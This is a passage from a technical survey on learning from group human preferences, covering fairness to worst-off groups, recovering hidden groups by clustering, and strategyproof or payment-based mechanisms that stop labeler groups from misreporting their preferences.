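On the coffee data, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone did worse for the worst-off group than giving every coffee an equal chance. They raised the population average by putting more probability on coffees that several groups disliked. Allowing larger departures from equal chances hurt the worst-off group under the single lotteries and helped it under GLHF with groups.

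The result of 1.08 is far better than the theory suggests, because perfectly reliable choices correspond to an infinite β, for which the distortion factor is infinite. When choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4, the results were 1.09 for GLHF with groups and 1.27 for the von Neumann winner, compared with a theoretical factor of 2.07. Theorem 4 is also uninformative at this scale. With about 3,000 training users, its bound for the smallest group, people aged 45 or over, is around 2.6.

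The setting also made it hard for any method to do badly. The KL limit of 0.5 kept every lottery fairly close to equal chances. Equal chances had a distortion of 1.12, so even the group with the most to gain could have improved on them by only about 12% with a fixed lottery of its own. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, which favours methods that use group memberships. They compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so the experiment shows that using memberships helps, but not whether a simpler method that uses them would do as well.

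The written answers in the table are six explanations of why the sky is blue, which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen personas. This part of the study used no human preferences. Giving each answer an equal chance did badly here partly because two of the six were wrong. With active sampling, GLHF needed about half as many comparisons to reach the level it reached with random pairs.

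### When the labels are missing

GLHF requires knowing which groups each user belongs to. If the data contain no group labels and each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues think it is hopeless to sort people into groups. They point to earlier proofs that different mixtures of ranking models can produce identical comparison data. The 50% rate in the first example, for instance, could come from one indifferent group or from two opposed ones.

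Recovering the groups therefore requires several comparisons from each person. Suppose one hidden group values A one unit of reward more than B, and the other values B one unit more than A, so that the first chooses A 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. Even a learner that already knows these rates and assigns each person to a group by majority vote gets 27% of people wrong after one comparison each, 12% after five and 3% after fifteen. Adding people to the dataset doesn't reduce these error rates.

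Learning a single shared policy requires less than this, because the learner has to know what the hidden groups want and how common they are, but not who belongs to which group. In the example with A, B and C, two comparisons per person were enough to find the favourite, although many individuals would still have been hard to classify.

The clustering bound of Park and colleagues limits the average loss per person but doesn't guarantee that the clusters match the real groups. A newer method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), has a weaker theorem but encouraging experimental results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* for robot makers who can't practically validate a separate policy for every customer. Users label short stretches of robot movement as good or bad, and the developer chooses the number of clusters.

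PREC first learns a general description of the movements without using any labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and retraining every reward model. Retraining gives full weight to the users assigned to a model and a small weight to everyone else. That small weight, the "leak", keeps a reward model from depending entirely on two or three users when its cluster is small. The theorem shows that, with fixed prior probabilities for the clusters, these steps never worsen a certain objective and that its value converges. The method could still settle on the wrong clusters, because the theorem doesn't rule out a poor solution that neither step can improve.

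In the clustering test, 30 simulated users gave 50 labels each. Kim and colleagues measured the clusters with the silhouette score, which is at most 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. They computed it from the users' true preferences, which they knew because they had created the users.

| Number of clusters | PREC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
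| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Unlike PREC, the best alternatives had direct access to the features that determined users' preferences. But they estimated each user's preferences separately before clustering, while PREC combined the labels of similar users from the start. PREC's advantage is largest with five clusters, where it is harder to place a user from a few labels. A high score shows that users in a cluster want similar things, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the clusters match known groups.

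PREC also generally produced higher average utility, a higher geometric mean and better results for the worst-off 30% of users than either a single policy or a separate policy for each user. This largely held when Kim and colleagues corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The leak raised the average utility of the worst-off 30% on all four simulated robots, from 0.364 to 0.481 on one and by much less on the others.

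These experiments used 50 to 100 labels per user, far more than the single comparison in the impossibility result. A good or bad label also gives some information about the level of a reward, which a comparison does not. Like GLHF, PREC serves different people with different policies. If a developer used its clusters to choose one policy by max-min welfare, the number of clusters would partly determine who counts as worst off. With two clusters, for example, a small third group would be merged into one of them.

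## Groups that misreport their preferences

The guarantees so far assume that every group chooses according to its true rewards. The bounds for pessimistic learners shrink to zero as n grows, but they define welfare by the rewards that the recorded choices reflect. If a group chooses as though it had different rewards, more comparisons only make the learner's estimate of those false rewards more precise.

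### How exaggeration pays

Suppose a learner must choose between responses A and B for two groups. The value of each response is measured relative to a standard reply, which is worth 0 to both groups.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Utilitarian | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both rules choose B, but group 1 would rather have A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group exaggerates by choosing more consistently. If group 1 acts as though A were worth 3, it chooses A over the standard reply 95% of the time instead of 88%, and A over B 88% of the time instead of 73%. A's estimated utilitarian welfare rises to 1.75, and the learner switches to A. Group 1 gains 1, group 2 loses 1.5, and true utilitarian welfare falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

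The same exaggeration fails under max-min welfare, because A's score is still the 0.5 it gives group 2. Group 1 has to understate how much it values B instead. If it chooses B over the standard reply only half the time, as though B were worth 0, B's score falls to 0 and A wins.

| Group 1's behaviour | Utilitarian choice | Max-min choice | Chance of A if max-min allows lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
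| Sincere | B | B | 40% |
| Acts as if A were worth 3 | A | B | 29% |
| Acts as if B were worth 0 | A | A | 57% |

With lotteries, group 1 even hurts itself by overstating the value of A, because it then looks better off and the max-min learner shifts probability towards group 2's favourite.

### Strategyproofness

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) analyses this problem for linear rewards and utilitarian welfare. Each of its "labelers" corresponds to a group here. A group can misreport by choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model with false weights θ̃_m instead of its true weights θ_m, but it cannot change which pairs it sees.

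A learning method is strategyproof if no group can raise its own expected value by misreporting its preferences, whatever data the other groups supply. It is ε-strategyproof if no group can gain more than ε by misreporting. The definition does not cover choices that fit no linear reward, such as deliberate cycles.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the pessimistic utilitarian rule from the March 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues is not strategyproof. Their counterexample has two responses, *a* with features (1/2, 1/2) and *b* with features (3/4, 0). The first group's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). Average welfare is 1/2 for *a* and 3/8 for *b*, so with unlimited data the rule chooses *a*, which gives the first group 1/2. If the first group reports (1, −1), the estimated average welfare falls to 1/4 for *a* and stays at 3/8 for *b*. The rule then chooses *b*, which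 gives the first group 3/4. The argument requires only that the rule maximize average reward once the estimates are exact, so it also applies to utilitarian welfare in the 2026 revision.

The same false report works against the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues when the second group's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Sincere reports give minimum rewards of 1/2 for *a* and 3/8 for *b*. The false report lowers the minimum for *a* to 0 and leaves the minimum for *b* unchanged.

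A single group can greatly reduce average welfare by misreporting its preferences. In a version of the paper's second example with eleven groups, ten groups value *a* at about 1 and *b* at 0. The eleventh values *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.01. If the learner allows rewards of up to 10, the eleventh group can claim to value *b* at 10, which is just enough to outweigh the others. The learner then chooses *b*, and average welfare falls from about 0.91 to less than 0.001. Capping rewards at 2 would prevent this, but the developer would have to know that no group's true rewards exceed 2.

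### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with M groups, any strategyproof method has a worst-case utilitarian suboptimality of at least (M − 1)/M, no matter how many comparisons it gets. With five groups, the worst-case loss is at least 0.8, when the best policy has a welfare of about 1.

The proof turns an election into a learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a group that values its first choice at 1, its second at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof learning method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, which always elects the same voter's favourite. Suppose there are M voters, and everybody except the dictator ranks the dictator's favourite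 last and the dictator's second choice first. The dictator's favourite wins with an average value of about 1/M, while the dictator's second choice has an average value close to 1. A rule with only two possible winners does no better, because every voter may rank both near the bottom.

The proof for randomized policies has a gap. It relies on a later theorem by Gibbard, which requires honesty to be the best strategy for every set of rewards that fits a voter's ranking, but the construction gives each ranking only one set of rewards.

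A simpler argument shows that a strategyproof method can still achieve as little as 1/M of the best welfare, even with randomized policies. Suppose each group has a different favourite response, worth c to that group, and values all the others at 0. A group's value is then c times the chance that it gets its favourite. A group would misreport its c if that raised this chance, so under a strategyproof method the chance cannot depend on the group's own c. When c is tiny for every group, at least one group gets its favourite with probability 1/M or less. If that group's c alone rises to 1, its chance stays the same, so the method achieves at most about 1/M of the best welfare.

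Choosing a group at random and using its favourite response matches this ratio when rewards are never negative. Each group gets its favourite at least 1/M of the time, and the best shared policy cannot give it anything better.

If the developer chooses a welfare-maximizing rule, its error vanishes with more data as long as groups report their preferences sincerely, but the rule gives them a reason to misreport. A strategyproof rule removes that reason by ignoring how strongly groups say they feel, and more data cannot make up for the lost information. But the lower bound on its error is for the worst case, so a strategyproof rule can do much better when the possible policies or the groups' preferences have a helpful structure.

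### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues use such a structure in their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit each group's weights separately and build a confidence set for each group.
2. Take one weight vector from each set and find the median across groups, separately for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of vectors.
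3. Score each policy by its lowest value over all these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The algorithm requires the set of average feature vectors that policies can produce to be a box, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If the rewards are known exactly, the best policy for the median weights maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. With an odd number of groups, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

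Suppose five groups have brevity weights of 1, 0.5, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. The average is −0.06 and the median is −0.4, so an averaging rule and a median rule both choose long answers. If the first group reports 2 instead of 1, the average rises to 0.14 and the averaging rule switches to short answers, but the median stays the same. The first group could change the median only by reporting a weight below −0.4, which would move the median further toward long answers.

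The box assumption is strong because it requires the features to vary independently. In the election example they cannot, since a policy that gives one response more often must give the others less often. A medical assistant probably can't give the briefest and the most detailed answer at once either. With only two groups, the usual median is the average, so a group can again gain by exaggerating. Always taking the lower of the two middle values prevents this, but then a feature gets a positive weight only if both groups want it.

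When the learner has to estimate rewards from comparisons, the method is only approximately strategyproof. If a group cares slightly about a feature, its confidence set may include weights of the opposite sign, and the group can exaggerate to rule them out. Theorem 4.1 limits the gain to

constant × κ_m × √((d + log(M/δ))/n),

where κ_m is the largest coverage coefficient of group m's data over all policies. The bounds for sincere data depend only on coverage of the best policy, but a false report could lead the learner to almost any policy. With d = 10 and κ_m = 2, limiting the gain to 0.1 takes about 4,000 comparisons per group, before constants and logarithms.

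If all groups are sincere, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

√(d log(M/δ)/M) + M × C* × √((d + log(M/δ))/n).

The first term is the error from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks only as the number of groups grows. The second is the estimation error, which the factor M increases as groups are added. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 and C* = 1, a developer needs 1,000 groups with a billion comparisons each to reduce both terms to 0.1. Without the factor M, 1,000 comparisons per group would be enough for the second term.

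The factor M is probably an artefact of the proof, which changes the groups' weights from estimated to true one group at a time and adds up the changes. The median of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them. Bounding each feature separately would therefore replace M with a factor that depends on the features and how well the data cover them.

The first term has a more serious problem, because the lemma behind it equates the population's median weight with its mean. The two are equal for symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose a policy can set one feature anywhere between −1 and 1, and 70% of groups give that feature a weight of −1 while 30% give it a weight of 5. The mean weight is 0.8, so the best policy sets the feature to 1, for a welfare of 0.8. The median weight is −1, so the median rule sets the feature to −1, for a welfare of −0.8.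 Adding more groups or comparisons does not remove this loss of 1.6.

If the box assumption holds and the data cover every feature, the loss vanishes when the median and average weights have the same sign on every feature. This can happen with only a few groups, as in the brevity example. The signs differ when a minority with strong preferences should outweigh a majority with weak ones.

### Paying for influence

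The lower bound applies to groups that care only about the policy. Park and colleagues avoid it by assuming that groups also care about money and charging them for their influence. Each group reports its probability of preferring each available response, and the developer chooses the combined probabilities that minimize the total distance to the reports. A group's utility is the negative of the distance between its true probabilities and the combined ones, minus the charge. The charge follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) principle, under which each participant pays for the harm its presence does to the others.

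For example, if distance is squared, the best combination is the average. Suppose three groups prefer A to B with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, but it would be 0.3 without the third group. The third group's presence raises the others' total squared distance from 0.02 to 0.10, so it pays 0.08. Its own squared distance is 0.16, which makes its total cost 0.24. If it claims a probability of 1, the average moves closer to 0.9, but the charge rises and the total cost becomes 0.243.

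A group does best by reporting its preferences honestly, because its total cost equals the sum of everyone's distances minus an amount the group cannot influence. The developer's rule minimizes this sum when the group is honest.

The argument assumes that a unit of money matters as much as a unit of distance to every group. If charges mattered half as much to the third group, perhaps because it is wealthy, claiming a probability of 1 would lower its total cost from 0.200 to 0.189. The developer could still pay each participant a fixed fee without changing the incentives, since the fee doesn't depend on the report. Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless consider payments often impractical.

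Park and colleagues prove their result for probabilities that groups report directly, and they don't give a version for finite comparison data. They say the mechanism extends to rewards but don't prove it. In the squared-distance example, honesty is no longer exactly optimal when the developer estimates the probabilities from choices. With 100 comparisons, a group whose true probability of choosing an option is 0.9 does best by choosing it at a rate of about 0.904, because rates closer to 0 or 1 give less noisy estimates. The gain is negligible and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so the guarantee still holds approximately in this case.

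*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) presents a related payment scheme in which participants report whole reward models, and it bounds the welfare lost to errors in those models. If every reported reward is within ε of the true one and the participants' weights add up to 1, maximizing the reported welfare loses at most 2ε. Better estimates therefore reduce the loss towards zero, provided that the payments lead participants to report honestly.

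### Menus and votes

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, asked which rules are strategyproof when groups report their linear rewards directly. They assume a model that chooses between two responses to each query, and they summarize its behaviour by an "impact" vector, which averages the feature differences between the responses, weighted by how far the model's choice probabilities depart from 1/2. A group's gain over a coin toss is the dot product of its reward weights and this vector, so every welfare question becomes a question of which impact vector to choose.

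Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each group, the other groups' reports determine a menu of available impacts and the rule always delivers the one that the group likes best. A group has no reason to lie, because its own report cannot enlarge its menu. This result does not give a usable list of strategyproof rules, and they note that a full description is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a few options.

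One rule that fits the menu condition holds a separate vote on each query. It counts only which response each group prefers, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. It resembles the median method, with queries in place of features, and it doesn't need the box assumption because the model can answer each query independently. But a nearly indifferent majority can still outvote a minority with strong preferences.

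Another such rule is the random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one randomly chosen group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one set of model parameters can produce the same expected impact as this rule, exactly or in the limit, so the developer needn't train a model for each group. Ordinary pooled training leads to this outcome if people choose without noise, the same mix of people labels every query, and the model picks responses at random according to the fitted probabilities.

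Other uses of pooled data are open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work showing that pooled training can implicitly follow the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. People can then gain by misreporting, for example by voting against their favourite's closest rival even when they like that rival.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the question of how to estimate preferences, so their results don't determine how many comparisons these rules need. A vote on a query requires only knowing which response each group prefers. This is easy to estimate when a group chooses one response 90% of the time and hard when it chooses it 51% of the time, although an error in the second case does the group little harm.

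### People who answer carelessly

Comparisons can also be unreliable because people put in too little effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore model effort and truthfulness together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying people according to how often their pairwise comparisons agree with those of their peers. Under a condition on how people's information is related, truthful answers give the best distribution of payments.

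With several groups, a developer should compare clinicians with other clinicians, because a clinician who is compared with patients and expects them to disagree could earn more by answering as a patient would. The payments still don't remove the incentive to influence the policy. Someone who cares enough about the result may give up some of the payment to change it, and a group whose members all exaggerate in the same way would still agree with one another.
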